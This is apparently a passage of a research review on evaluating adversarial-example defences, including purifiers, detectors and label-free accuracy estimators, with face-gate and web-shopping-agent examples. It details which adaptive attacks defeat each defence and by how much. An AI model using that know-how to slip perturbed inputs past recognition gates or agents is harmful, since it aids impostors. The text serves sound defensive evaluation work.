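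| Evaluation of DiffPure, as listed by Li and colleagues | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with a crude stand-in for the purifier's gradient | 90.49% | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | 90.07% | 71.29% |
| Chen and colleagues | 90.97% | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim | 90.43% | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | 90.49% | 45.83% |

Some of these entries differ from the original reports. The table gives 71.29% for Nie and colleagues' evaluation, originally 70.64%, and 51.13% for Lee and Kim's, originally 46.84%. The second difference is about as large as could plausibly occur by chance with 512 images. These differences don't change the main result, a fall of about 25 points from the first report.

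DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell because the attacks improved, while the purifier itself stayed the same. Li and colleagues' new purifier beats DiffPure by an average of 4.4 points on CIFAR-10, but the choice of attack changes DiffPure's accuracy by more than 35 points. A difference in accuracy between purifiers from different papers may therefore mostly reflect a difference in the attacks.

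The size of the correction also depends on the norm. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's robust accuracy was 79.45% under their recommended attack and 81.70% under AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. For the ℓ∞ budget, the same two attacks gave 46.84% and 63.60%. "DiffPure's robust accuracy is 46%" is therefore incomplete without the norm and the budget.

Other purifiers lost more accuracy in Lee and Kim's tests. GDMP, a diffusion purifier, dropped from 75.59% to 24.06%, and DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, dropped from 47.18% to zero. SODEF is added to a classifier that already has a robust accuracy of 53.69%. Under the memory-saving method, SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.76%, but with the direct gradient the figure was 49.28%, so SODEF had made the classifier easier to attack.

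Li and colleagues doubled the number of attack steps against DiffPure, and separately the number of random runs per step, and the result stayed near 46%. This shows that their attack had reached its limit, which is some evidence that the figure is stable, but a different kind of attack might still change it. Räber and colleagues raise a related problem with Lee and Kim's work, which proposed an improved purifier but tested it only with the attack that had defeated the older ones, without designing a new attack for it.

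Papers in 2026 still evaluate purifiers in different ways. Dou and colleagues list DiffPure at 42.20% accuracy for the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use half that budget and report the attacker's success rate instead of accuracy. In their tests, an attack on the classifier alone succeeded against DiffPure 6.0% of the time, and one prepared on a different diffusion purifier succeeded 63.6% of the time.

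The strongest objection here is that the low figures may describe a rare situation, because few real attackers may know which purifier they face. Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) take this view in *FlowPure*. Their main test assumes an attacker who has the classifier but doesn't know a purifier is present. They argue that this is realistic because many operators deploy models whose parameters anyone can download, and because attackers often have little chance to probe the finished system. They may well be right about the typical attacker. But an operator can't tell from a picture what its sender knew, and the 63.6% suggests that keeping the exact purifier secret offers limited protection.

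### Several tries at a random purifier

Since a random purifier may answer differently each time, Collaert and colleagues submit each attacked image ten times and report two figures. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the system labels image i correctly on try j, and 0 otherwise, with N tries per image:

average = (1/n) · Σᵢ (1/N) · Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

worst case = (1/n) · Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

The average is the ordinary robust accuracy over all tries. The worst case counts one wrong answer in ten tries as a success for the attacker.

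Two purifiers can have the same ordinary robust accuracy of 70% but very different worst cases over ten tries. Suppose the first always handles the same 70% of images and always fails on the rest. Its worst case is also 70%. The second has a 70% chance of handling any image on each try, so its chance of getting one image right all ten times is 0.7¹⁰, which makes its worst case about 2.8%.

The two figures are the same when a purifier has no randomness. The learned compression purifiers that Räber and colleagues tested are deterministic, so sending the same picture again does not help the attacker. The attacker can still send a different picture or use a larger budget. Of their two purifiers, the one that did better at a budget of 4/255 scored 39.00% at that budget, 21.10% at 8/255 and 6.40% at 16/255.

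Randomness makes an attack harder because the attacker must prepare a perturbation without knowing which random numbers the purifier will draw. Liu and Wei measured how much of DiffPure-style robustness comes from this. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 71.9% under their ordinary attack, 59.3% under an attack that averages over many random draws, and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same draws. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, fixing the draws reduced robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

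They regard the lower figures as the real robustness and attribute the rest to attacks aimed in the wrong direction. For a single attempt, 23.7% seems too pessimistic a forecast, since no real attacker knows the draws in advance. Not knowing them is less of an obstacle if he can try again, because each attempt brings fresh draws and he needs only one that suits his perturbation.

Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on how the system responds to failed attempts. An impostor gets few chances at a gate that locks after three refusals, but a website that accepts unlimited uploads lets him keep trying, so the worst case matters more there. Collaert and colleagues report that every purifier they tested, including their own, lost much of its robustness under the strongest adaptive attack they used.

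### Two kinds of success at the gate

Wang and colleagues, whose face-recognition tests supplied the example of the gate, set four requirements for a defence:

- Accuracy: the system must still recognise genuine users.
- Security: it must withstand attacked pictures.
- Generalisation: with its settings unchanged, it must work against different attacks, attackers with different knowledge, and different budgets.
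- Resistance to adaptive attacks, which they consider the hardest of the four and say that many papers overlook.

A face recognition system can be secure against attack in two senses. In the stricter sense, it matches an attacked picture to the person who is really in it. In the looser sense, it only has to avoid matching the picture to the person the attacker wants to impersonate. The looser sense is enough for a gate, but not for a police search that has to name the person in a photograph.

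The results for five attacks on the face model show how much these two can differ. DiffPure's threshold is set so that the gate wrongly refuses 5% of genuine users. The attacks named in the table use different methods to find the perturbation, all with the same budget of 0.03.

| Attack | Accepted as the target, no purifier | Accepted as the target, DiffPure | Not matched to the real person, no purifier | Not matched to the real person, DiffPure |
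|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 0.4% | 51.92% | 13.00% |
| FGSM | 100% | 32.8% | 6.34% | 28.66% |
| CW | 100% | 0.0% | 42.12% | 7.68% |
| APGD | 100% | 17.4% | 95.20% | 30.08% |
| SGADV | 100% | 5.0% | 98.30% | 20.08% |

DiffPure accepted 32.8% of the FGSM pictures but only 0.4% of the PGD pictures, although FGSM is the cruder attack, building its perturbation in a single step where PGD takes many small ones. A vendor who tested only with PGD could honestly advertise a gate that stops 99.6% of attacks, yet an impostor using FGSM would get in about one time in three.

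In the FGSM row, the gate without a purifier accepted every picture as the target and also matched about 94% of them to the person really shown. This is possible because a gate compares a picture with one template at a time, so the same picture can match both people's templates. With DiffPure, far fewer pictures passed as the target, but the share that the system failed to match to the real person rose from 6.34% to 28.66%. The higher threshold probably accounts for some of this. Purification therefore improved the gate's results but would have made the police search's results worse.

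Wang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival filter, go further and say that DiffPure's gain came mainly from the higher threshold rather than from purification. They returned the threshold to 0.61, the value used for the undefended gate, and tried two attacks that can be prepared without access to the system. With DiffPure, the gate accepted 94.77% and 89.80% of these pictures, against 95.00% and 91.50% without a purifier, so purification did almost nothing. This claim is too broad, because DiffPure did help against attacks made with full access to the face model. At the same threshold, it cut the acceptance of SGADV pictures from 100% to 69.4%, which is a real effect but still a poor result for a gate.

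### When accuracy is all that a user needs

Someone who runs a photo-sorting service might reply that they only want correct labels. If the system labels most attacked pictures correctly, it makes no difference to them whether the purifier erased, smoothed or painted over the perturbation.

Accuracy is enough for many uses. It is the right measure when the task stays the same, the operator knows roughly what attacks to expect, and the labelled data resemble the inputs the model receives in use. Any of these conditions can fail in practice.

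A task can change even when the software stays the same. Suppose the gate's operator gets complaints because the system turns away one genuine employee in twenty, so he lowers the threshold until it turns away about one in three hundred. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a change of that size raised DiffPure's acceptance of PGD pictures from 0.4% to 69%, and of FGSM pictures from 32.8% to 98.4%. DiffPure processed the pictures in the same way at both thresholds. In many pictures, the remaining perturbation was too weak to pass the stricter threshold but strong enough to pass the lower one. If DiffPure had restored the pictures, the impostors would have looked like themselves at either threshold.

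An operator can test against the attacks he knows, but attackers don't have to stay within the budget he tested. Under the APGD attack, DiffPure accepted 17.4% of pictures at the tested budget, 1.4% at half that budget and 92.8% at twice that budget. The type of attack also matters, even when the purifier was trained on it. Liu and colleagues trained their purifier on the same nine attacks they later used to test it, in a setting where the attacker did not know about the defence. With one classifier, accuracy still ranged from 58.52% to 84.28% depending on the attack.

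The lack of labels is the hardest problem to fix. An operator could pay people to label a sample of live traffic and measure accuracy on it, but attacks are usually a small part of the traffic. Li and colleagues' accuracy figures for DiffPure are 90.49% on clean images and 45.83% on attacked ones. If one image in a thousand is attacked, overall accuracy is 90.45%. If attackers switched to a new attack that always succeeds, it would fall to 90.40%. To detect a drop that small with any confidence, the operator would need labels for more than a million images.

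The gate's operator soon learns about false rejects without having to label any data, because employees who are wrongly refused will complain. An impostor who gets in has no reason to report the mistake, so the operator gets no such labels for false accepts.

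## What can be known about an input without its true label

When a picture arrives at the gate, the operator cannot look up its label, but still has quite a lot to work with:

- the picture as it arrived, and any purified copies of it
- the system's outputs, such as the similarity score, and its internal activations, i.e. the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer
- a calibration set of clean pictures that the operator collected, and usually labelled, before opening the gate
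- recent traffic, which may run to many thousands of pictures without labels
- labels that arrive late, through complaints and audits

For live inputs, the correct answer comes only from late labels, which arrive after the door has opened or stayed shut. Complaints reveal false rejects but not false accepts. An audit can reveal both if a guard checks the identity cards of visitors picked at random. Where there is no card to check, auditors have to label pictures by eye, which is slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, three human labellers each spent several days on 5,258 images, half of them attacked and half the clean versions, and marked their confidence as low when the class was very hard to make out. Even a reliable audit shows only whether the classifier's answer was correct, not whether anyone had perturbed the picture.

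### One image, two possible labels

No purifier can be sure of restoring a picture that lies halfway between two photographs. If the photographs belong to different classes, the same problem affects the label:

1. Let x_A be a clean image of class A and x_B a clean image of class B, and suppose that some image x' lies within ε of both.
2. An attacker who starts from x_A can submit x', and so can an attacker who starts from x_B.
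3. Any system that looks only at the image computes some function g(x'). The image is identical in both cases, so g gives the same output in both.
4. If that output is A, it is wrong when the attacker started from x_B. If it is B, it is wrong when he started from x_A.

Randomness doesn't get around this. If the system answers A with probability p_A and B with probability p_B, then

p_A + p_B ≤ 1

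so in at least one of the two cases it is right no more than half the time. Internal activations and purified copies don't help either, because the system computes them from x' as well. The operator needs something from outside the picture, such as a badge or a second camera.

"Right" here means the label of the clean original, which is the natural reading at a gate. The system could also refuse to answer, but if x' is an unaltered photograph, the refusal is a false alarm.

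*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) turns this argument into a calculation for a whole data set with two classes. Each labelled image is a point, and a line joins two points of different classes if an attacker could turn both images into the same one. For every line in this "conflict graph", a classifier's chances of being right on the two images, each under its worst perturbation, add up to at most 1. The best probabilities that satisfy this constraint for every line set a limit that no classifier can beat.

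*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the method to many classes, where it also matters whether an attacker can turn three or more images into the same image. Suppose there are three images from three classes, and the attacker can make any two of them identical. A system could still classify each one correctly half the time if the attacker cannot make all three identical, but at most a third of the time on average if the attacker can.

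These limits apply only to the images in the data set. If no two images of different classes are close enough to collide, the graph has no lines and the calculation allows perfect accuracy, even though colliding pairs may exist among images nobody collected. So the argument doesn't show that ambiguous images are common, but an operator who trusts a label-free check has to assume that the image being checked isn't ambiguous.

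### What the usual checks assume

Even a large amount of unlabelled traffic cannot by itself make up for the missing labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for an operator who perfectly knows both the labelled training distribution and the distribution of live inputs. The operator can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the live inputs only if some further assumption fixes how labels relate to those inputs.

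Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 98% of sharp pictures and 70% of blurred ones. A tenth of the calibration pictures are blurred, but half of the recent traffic is. If the extra blurred pictures are ordinary ones, perhaps because the lens is dirty, accuracy has dropped to 84%. If attackers sent the extra pictures and each one fooled the classifier, accuracy is about 53%. The pictures, and therefore the classifier's outputs, could look the same in both cases.

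Label-free methods usually rely on one or more of these assumptions:

- **Covariate shift.** The mix of inputs changes, but a given picture still goes with the same label as before, and live inputs stay within the range of the training data.
- **Label shift.** Some classes become more or less common, but the pictures within each class look as they did before.
- **Separate errors.** When the classifier is wrong, other models tend to give different answers.
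- **Visible traces.** A perturbation that changes the answer also disturbs something that the operator can measure.

An attacker can break the first two assumptions by perturbing pictures. A perturbed picture of a cat may lie outside the range of the training data, and the classifier doesn't treat it as similar to the earlier cat pictures. The other two assumptions are harder to judge in advance, and most of the evidence below is about whether they hold.

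### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled traffic

Garg and colleagues also propose a simple estimator, ATC. It uses labelled calibration data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of live inputs below the same threshold then estimates the live error rate. Across several benchmarks with natural or simulated shifts, they found ATC two to four times as accurate as earlier methods.

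A different approach uses disagreement between models. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, start from a deployed classifier f and a batch of unlabelled inputs, and proceed as follows:

1. Train a group of new models, an ensemble, on the original training data, possibly also using the unlabelled inputs.
2. Mark an input as misclassified if too few of these models agree with f on it.
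3. Give each marked input a provisional label that differs from f's answer, for example the ensemble's majority vote.
4. Train a new ensemble that also takes these provisional labels into account, and repeat.

The estimated accuracy is the share of inputs that remain unmarked. Repetition matters because a single ensemble often makes the same mistakes as f and so misses many of them. The provisional labels don't all have to be correct, since they are used to make the ensemble disagree with f where f is probably wrong.

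A theorem bounds how far the method's estimate can be from the truth if the ensemble meets three conditions. It must rarely err where f is right, it must mostly disagree with f on the inputs it has already marked, and on f's remaining errors its models must either be right or disagree with each other. Suppose that f's true error rate is 20%, that the models err on 1% of the inputs f gets right and agree with f on 2% of the marked inputs, and that two models differ on 80% of the remaining errors. With an agreement threshold of three quarters, the estimate is then within about 3 percentage points of the truth.

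Chen and colleagues tested the method on 59 tasks. As they point out, it makes no explicit assumption about the test data, but the third condition implies one. If perturbations lead f and every model in the ensemble to the same wrong label on each test input, the method marks no inputs and estimates the accuracy as 100% when it is zero.

A second model can also help to judge a single prediction. *Great Models Think Alike* (Deng, Xiong and Hooi, 2023) compares a classifier with a foundation model, a large general-purpose network trained by others. The two networks represent an image as different lists of numbers, often of different lengths, so the lists cannot be compared directly. Instead, the method uses each network's lists to rank the classifier's training images by their similarity to the new image. It then scores, from 0 to 1, how high the classifier's nearest neighbours appear in the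 foundation model's ranking. If the classifier places a new image among wolves and the foundation model places it among huskies, the score is low.

On ImageNet, predictions with higher scores were more often correct. Deng and colleagues use the score to adjust the classifier's confidence without changing its answer, which improved the detection of errors on both ordinary and naturally shifted data. Computing the score required no labels, but they used labelled validation data to choose its weight. Their experiments address natural errors, where two networks trained differently are unlikely to make the same mistake, whereas an attacker can look for a perturbation that causes both networks to make the same mistake.

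### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Error estimates made without labels can be too optimistic even without an attacker. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that methods based on confidence tended to understate a radar detector's error rate as conditions changed. Comparing the overall distribution of the detector's outputs with that of the training labels worked better.

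An attack can move estimates of a classifier's error rate in the wrong direction. In *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) fitted several estimators to CIFAR-10 images with ordinary damage such as snow and motion blur, then attacked every image in the test set and compared the predicted error rates with the true one. Their own estimator, Projection Norm, trains a new network on the classifier's predicted labels for the unlabeled inputs and measures how far its parameters are from those of a network trained on the original data.

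| Budget, in steps of 1/255 | True error | Predicted from average confidence | Predicted from agreement of two classifiers | Predicted by ATC | Predicted by Projection Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 67.0% | 17.4% | 23.0% | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 96.0% | −0.3% | 18.4% | 1.3% | 31.8% |
| 2.5 | 99.9% | −6.4% | −3.4% | −2.4% | 25.1% |

An error rate can't be negative, but the fitted line gives negative values when the classifier is more confident on attacked images than it was on clean ones. The agreement column shows the same effect. Two separately trained classifiers must have agreed more often on the strongly attacked images than on the clean ones, even though the first was wrong almost every time. This violates the assumption that their errors are separate. Yu and colleagues did not test Chen and colleagues' self-training ensembles, which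 may do better because they are designed to find disagreement, but those also need models that don't all fail together.

Projection Norm did best of the estimators, but at a budget of 8 steps it predicted an error rate of only 28.1% when the true rate was 100%. The attack was designed to fool only the classifier. An attacker who also targeted the estimator could presumably push the prediction lower.

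This test was also easy in one respect, because every input was attacked. In real traffic, a few attacked pictures would be mixed with many clean ones. Projection Norm also needs a large batch. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with a hundred classes, its predictions explained 94% of the variation in error rates with 1,000 images per batch, but only 47% with 100. An operator could use it to notice a problem in a week's traffic, but not to tell whether a particular picture was attacked.

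### The oracle problem in software testing

Checking a classifier's output without the true label is a case of what software testers call the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever tells a tester the correct output for a given input, and many programs have none, often because nobody knows the correct output in advance. Testers often check a relation between outputs instead. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 37° can still check that the program gives the same value for 143°. If the two values differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug, but it may still be wrong if they match, since a program that returns zero for every angle would pass.

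Testers of neural networks also lack true labels for new data. *Aries* (2022) estimates accuracy without them, using information from older labelled data about how close inputs lie to the boundaries between classes. But an attacker, unlike a program bug, can adapt to the tester's checks. *Aries* acknowledges that a strong attack could invalidate the estimate by pushing inputs towards or away from those boundaries, and describes this as a concern for all such methods and an open problem.

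### A purifier that optimises a substitute for the label

Shi and colleagues built a purifier around a relation of this kind. Ideally, a purifier would change the attacked image x' just enough to minimise the classification loss, a measure of how far the classifier's output is from the true label y:

minimise L_cls(F(x' + d), y), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

where d is the purifier's own change to the image. At run time the operator knows neither y nor ε. Their method, SOAP, therefore replaces the classification loss with an auxiliary loss that needs no label. In the version that did best on CIFAR-10 with the smaller of two classifiers, this loss compares the classifier's raw outputs on two versions of the same image:

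L_aux = ‖F(a₁(x)) − F(a₂(x))‖²

During training, a₁ and a₂ are random flips, crops and added noise. At run time, the classifier processes the image itself and a flipped and cropped copy. If its outputs for the two are very different, something has probably disturbed the image.

SOAP then changes the pixels in five steps, each in the direction that reduces the auxiliary loss. This reverses the usual procedure for building an attack. SOAP repeats this with several purification budgets and keeps the smallest one that gives the lowest loss for that image. On average over the test images, the loss stopped falling at a purification budget slightly larger than the attacker's real budget, so the purifier seemed able to infer the strength of an attack from the input.

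SOAP's reported accuracy was 84.07% on clean images. With an attack budget of 8/255, it was 51.02% under a single-step attack and 51.42% under a many-step attack that reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to zero. When Shi and colleagues used the true labels to pick the best purification budget for each image, accuracy under the many-step attack rose to 62.29%. That gain of about 11 points depended on labels that an operator doesn't have.

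SOAP's original evaluation included an attack that took the auxiliary loss into account, but this did not make the attack stronger. In the main results, however, a single-step attack did more damage than a many-step one, which should not happen. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, saw this as evidence of a weak evaluation. They attacked the complete system, including the intermediate images that SOAP produces while purifying, and measured a robust accuracy of 3.7% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Classifying an image with SOAP took 518 times as long as without it.

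SOAP's weakness is that its auxiliary loss, which substitutes for the classification loss, is computed without the correct label. Shi and colleagues assumed that an image with a high classification loss would usually have a high auxiliary loss too, which can be true of ordinary attacks. But if the classifier gives the same wrong outputs for both versions of an image, the auxiliary loss is zero and SOAP makes no correction.

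Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine defences that adapt to each input, and all nine did worse than their original papers had reported. The table lists five that change the input, with CIFAR-10 results for perturbations of up to 8/255. Each of these defences uses a different substitute for the true label.

| What the defence uses instead of a label | Reported robust accuracy | Re-evaluated | Same classifier without the defence |
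|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency between two versions of the image (SOAP) | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| The classifier's own top label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| A detector's estimate that the image is perturbed | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Comparison with altered copies and other images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| A generative model's idea of a natural image | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The defence in the second row reinforces the label that already ranks first, as Zhang and colleagues' guidance does, and it produced no gain. The defences in the third and fourth rows each made a fairly robust classifier slightly worse, although Croce and colleagues ran the fourth on smaller batches than its inventors used, which may have weakened it. The generative model in the last row provided protection, but less than half as much as its paper reported.

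### Estimating the strength of an attack from the input

SOAP chooses a budget for each image, and other methods also try to estimate from the input how much purification it needs. Lin and colleagues tested this approach on their web-shopping agents by comparing SSNI, a diffusion purifier that estimates a noise level for each part of the page, with one that always uses the same level.

Each page showed five products, and the attacker, who did not know about the purifier, perturbed the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255. Lin and colleagues prepared eight perturbations for each of 60 pages and counted only the most harmful result. They measured clean accuracy on 200 other pages and chose a fixed noise level of 0.175 because its accuracy there equaled SSNI's, at 90.5%. Brackets in the table give 95% intervals.

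| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the input (SSNI) | 90.5% [86.0, 94.5] | 56.7% [43.3, 68.3] |
| Fixed at 0.175 | 90.5% [86.0, 94.5] | 75.0% [63.3, 85.0] |
| Fixed at 0.048 | 91.5% [87.5, 95.0] | 33.3% [21.7, 45.0] |

The fixed level of 0.175 was better by 18.3 points (interval 8.3 to 30.0). That is about 11 pages out of 60, but the gap was similar on 273 new pages with different kinds of product, at 17.9 points (interval 12.8 to 23.4).

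Varying the level according to the estimates did some good, since SSNI scored 23.3 points higher than the lowest row, which uses the average level SSNI chose on the attacked pages. But the levels SSNI chose were too low. When Lin and colleagues added smooth perturbations without fine detail, the estimated level on the altered photo rose by only about 1%, from 0.0785 to 0.0793, because the estimator barely distinguishes such perturbations from the content of an ordinary photograph.

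Estimating the location of the attack did not help either. Another purifier adds more noise where the agent's network is most active. Removing this feature changed robust accuracy by 3.3 points (interval −1.7 to 9.2), and by 1.6 points on the new pages.

These results apply to visible perturbations on shopping pages, and the comparison of noise levels used one agent model. On photographs containing text, at the usual budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 84.7% with SSNI and 22.8% without a defence, so SSNI may work well enough there. Lin and colleagues report no matching fixed level for that case. When the attacker knew the purifier and could prepare the attack on the same page, the score with a fixed level of 0.2 fell from 85.0% to 50.8%. SSNI's score fell from 45.0% to 30.0% in the same kind of test, but on only 20 pages.

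## Detection rates and what they leave out

The gate's operator can refuse suspicious pictures instead of repairing them, and send those visitors to a guard. Detector vendors usually cite a detection rate, which is the share of attacked test pictures that the detector flags. This seems closer to what the operator wants than robust accuracy, because it concerns whether a picture carries an attack and not only whether its label is right. But it is still an average over attacked test pictures, and most pictures at a real gate are clean.

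### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most detectors compute a score A(x) that should be higher for attacked inputs than for clean ones, and flag an input if the score reaches a threshold τ:

detection rate = share of attacked inputs with A(x) ≥ τ

false-alarm rate = share of clean inputs with A(x) ≥ τ

Lowering the threshold τ can raise the detection rate and the false-alarm rate but never reduce them. A detector that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

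The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Papers often reduce it to the area under the curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An area of 100% means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 50% is no better than guessing. An area near zero means attacked inputs almost always get lower, more normal scores than clean ones.

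The area under the ROC curve gives equal weight to all false-alarm rates, including those that no operator would accept. Suppose every attacked input scores higher than 80% of the clean inputs and lower than the other 20%. The area is then 80%, but the detector catches no attacks at any false-alarm rate below 20%.

The share of correct verdicts on a test set is even less informative. If half of the inputs are attacked, a detector that is right 60% of the time might catch 20% of attacks with no false alarms, or it might catch all of them and also flag 80% of the clean inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten detectors they examined and recommended that researchers report at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. Many papers now use false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% or both.

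### Setting the threshold from clean pictures

The operator has no samples of future attacks, but he can control the false-alarm rate with clean pictures alone. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use this procedure:

1. Collect n clean pictures that played no part in building the detector, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
2. Choose a false-alarm rate α and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
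3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag any later picture that scores above it.

With 999 calibration pictures and a false-alarm rate of 5%, k is 950. A new clean picture is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and the detector flags it only if it lands in the top 50. The operator doesn't need labels or attacked examples, but must be confident that the calibration pictures are clean and must have enough of them. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 pictures, because with fewer the threshold is infinite and the detector flags nothing.

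The argument assumes that later clean pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures. Even then, the 5% is an average over the calibration sets the operator might have collected. When Yun and colleagues calibrated on 5,000 images and tested on 5,000 others, the false-alarm rate was 5.58%. When the images had severe but harmless changes, the old threshold could flag too many, and recalibrating on clean images of the new kind brought the rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36%. An operator who replaces the camera therefore has to calibrate again.

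This procedure does not measure the detection rate. It would work equally well for a detector that scored every picture at random, which would flag 5% of clean pictures and 5% of attacked ones.

### A verifier tested by attackers who know it

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested a detector against adaptive attacks. An ordinary classifier labels the image, and a second network, the verifier, estimates how well the image fits that label. If ŷ is the classifier's answer and v(ŷ | x) is the probability that the verifier gives to it, the score is

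A(x) = 1 − v(ŷ | x)

If the classifier answers "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8. The threshold depends on the classifier's answer. For "cat", it is set so that 95% of the clean calibration images labelled "cat" score below it.

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images perturbed by up to 8/255 that fool both the classifier and the current version of the verifier. It learns to give these images their original label and to imitate the classifier on clean images. The attack also makes the classifier's internal activations resemble those of a clean image of the wrong class, a pattern that Vashagh and Razavi-Far call a signature.

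Each test used 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly before an attack made it assign them a wrong class chosen in advance. The attacker had full knowledge of both networks. The table gives averages over three training runs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Data set and budget | Area | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms | Attacks that pass |
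|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.1% | 21.5% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 3.0 | 64.5% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 80.8% | 24.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| SVHN, ℓ2, 3.0 | 71.5% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.9% | 29.0% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| STL-10, ℓ2, 3.0 | 87.9% | 47.2% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

The last two columns don't add up to 100%, presumably because the last one uses the separate thresholds for each class, which flagged 5.55% of clean CIFAR-10 images instead of 5%.

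On CIFAR-10, the verifier detected 39% of the ℓ∞ attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, and 57% passed. Results were almost the same for two other ℓ∞ attacks that were not used in its training. The ℓ2 attack was not used in training either, and 96% of those images passed. The verifier flagged only 2.7% of them at the same false-alarm rate, so it was less likely to flag an attacked image than a clean one. The area under the curve for this attack was 64.5%, which by itself would suggest a weak but useful detector.

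The change of norm is probably not the only reason for this drop. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 also allows a larger overall change than the ℓ∞ budget, which limits the ℓ2 length to about 1.74. The original STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels, so a perturbation of the same ℓ2 length, spread over the whole image, changes each pixel less. This may be why the verifier did better there.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested simpler detectors, each against an attack aimed at its own score. One used the classifier's confidence, i.e. its highest probability, and another used energy, which combines all of its raw outputs. Two more looked at internal activations. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

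| Detector | Area | Detection at 5% false alarms | Attacks that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.1% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| Confidence | 2.7% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Energy | 1.9% | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Distance from typical activations | 0.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 3.0% | 0.0% | 98.0% |

Areas this close to zero mean the attack made the images look more normal than clean ones. An operator could catch these images by reversing the rule and flagging whatever looks unusually normal, but an attacker who knew about the reversal could aim for an ordinary score.

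The verifier's advantage comes almost entirely from training against adaptive attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed this training, the verifier's area on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.66% to 0.98%, and the share of attacks that passed rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made detection slightly worse, with 57.2% of attacks passing when they were used and 51.1% when they were not.

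This is better evidence than exists for most detectors, because the attacks targeted the detector itself and every counted image fooled the classifier. But like robust accuracy, the detection rates are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them.

### What a flag or a pass is worth

The gate's operator wants to know how likely it is that a picture carries an attack, given that the detector flagged it or let it through. That also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that one input in 1,000 carries an attack and that the detector has roughly the verifier's rates, 39% detection and 5% false alarms. Out of a million inputs:

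| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 390 | 610 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Share attacked | 0.77% | 0.064% | 0.1% |

Only about 0.8% of the flagged inputs carry an attack, so a guard who checks them will see about 128 clean pictures for each attacked one. If the detector caught every attack but had the same false-alarm rate, still only about 2% of the flagged inputs would carry an attack.

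When a picture passes the detector, the chance that it carries an attack falls from 0.1% to about 0.064%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that "99.94% of accepted pictures are free of attacks", but the figure would be 99.90% without the detector because attacks are rare.

The calculation is simpler in odds, the number of attacked inputs per clean input. If d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

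odds after a flag = odds before × d / f

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Here a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 7.8 and a pass multiplies them by 0.64, whatever the base rate. If half of all inputs carried an attack, a flag would raise the chance from 50% to about 89%, and a pass would lower it to about 39%. A pass from this detector is therefore weak evidence at any site, though a flag can be strong evidence at a site under heavy attack. For the ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10, the factor for a pass is slightly above 1, so a picture that passed would be slightly more likely to carry an attack than an unchecked one.

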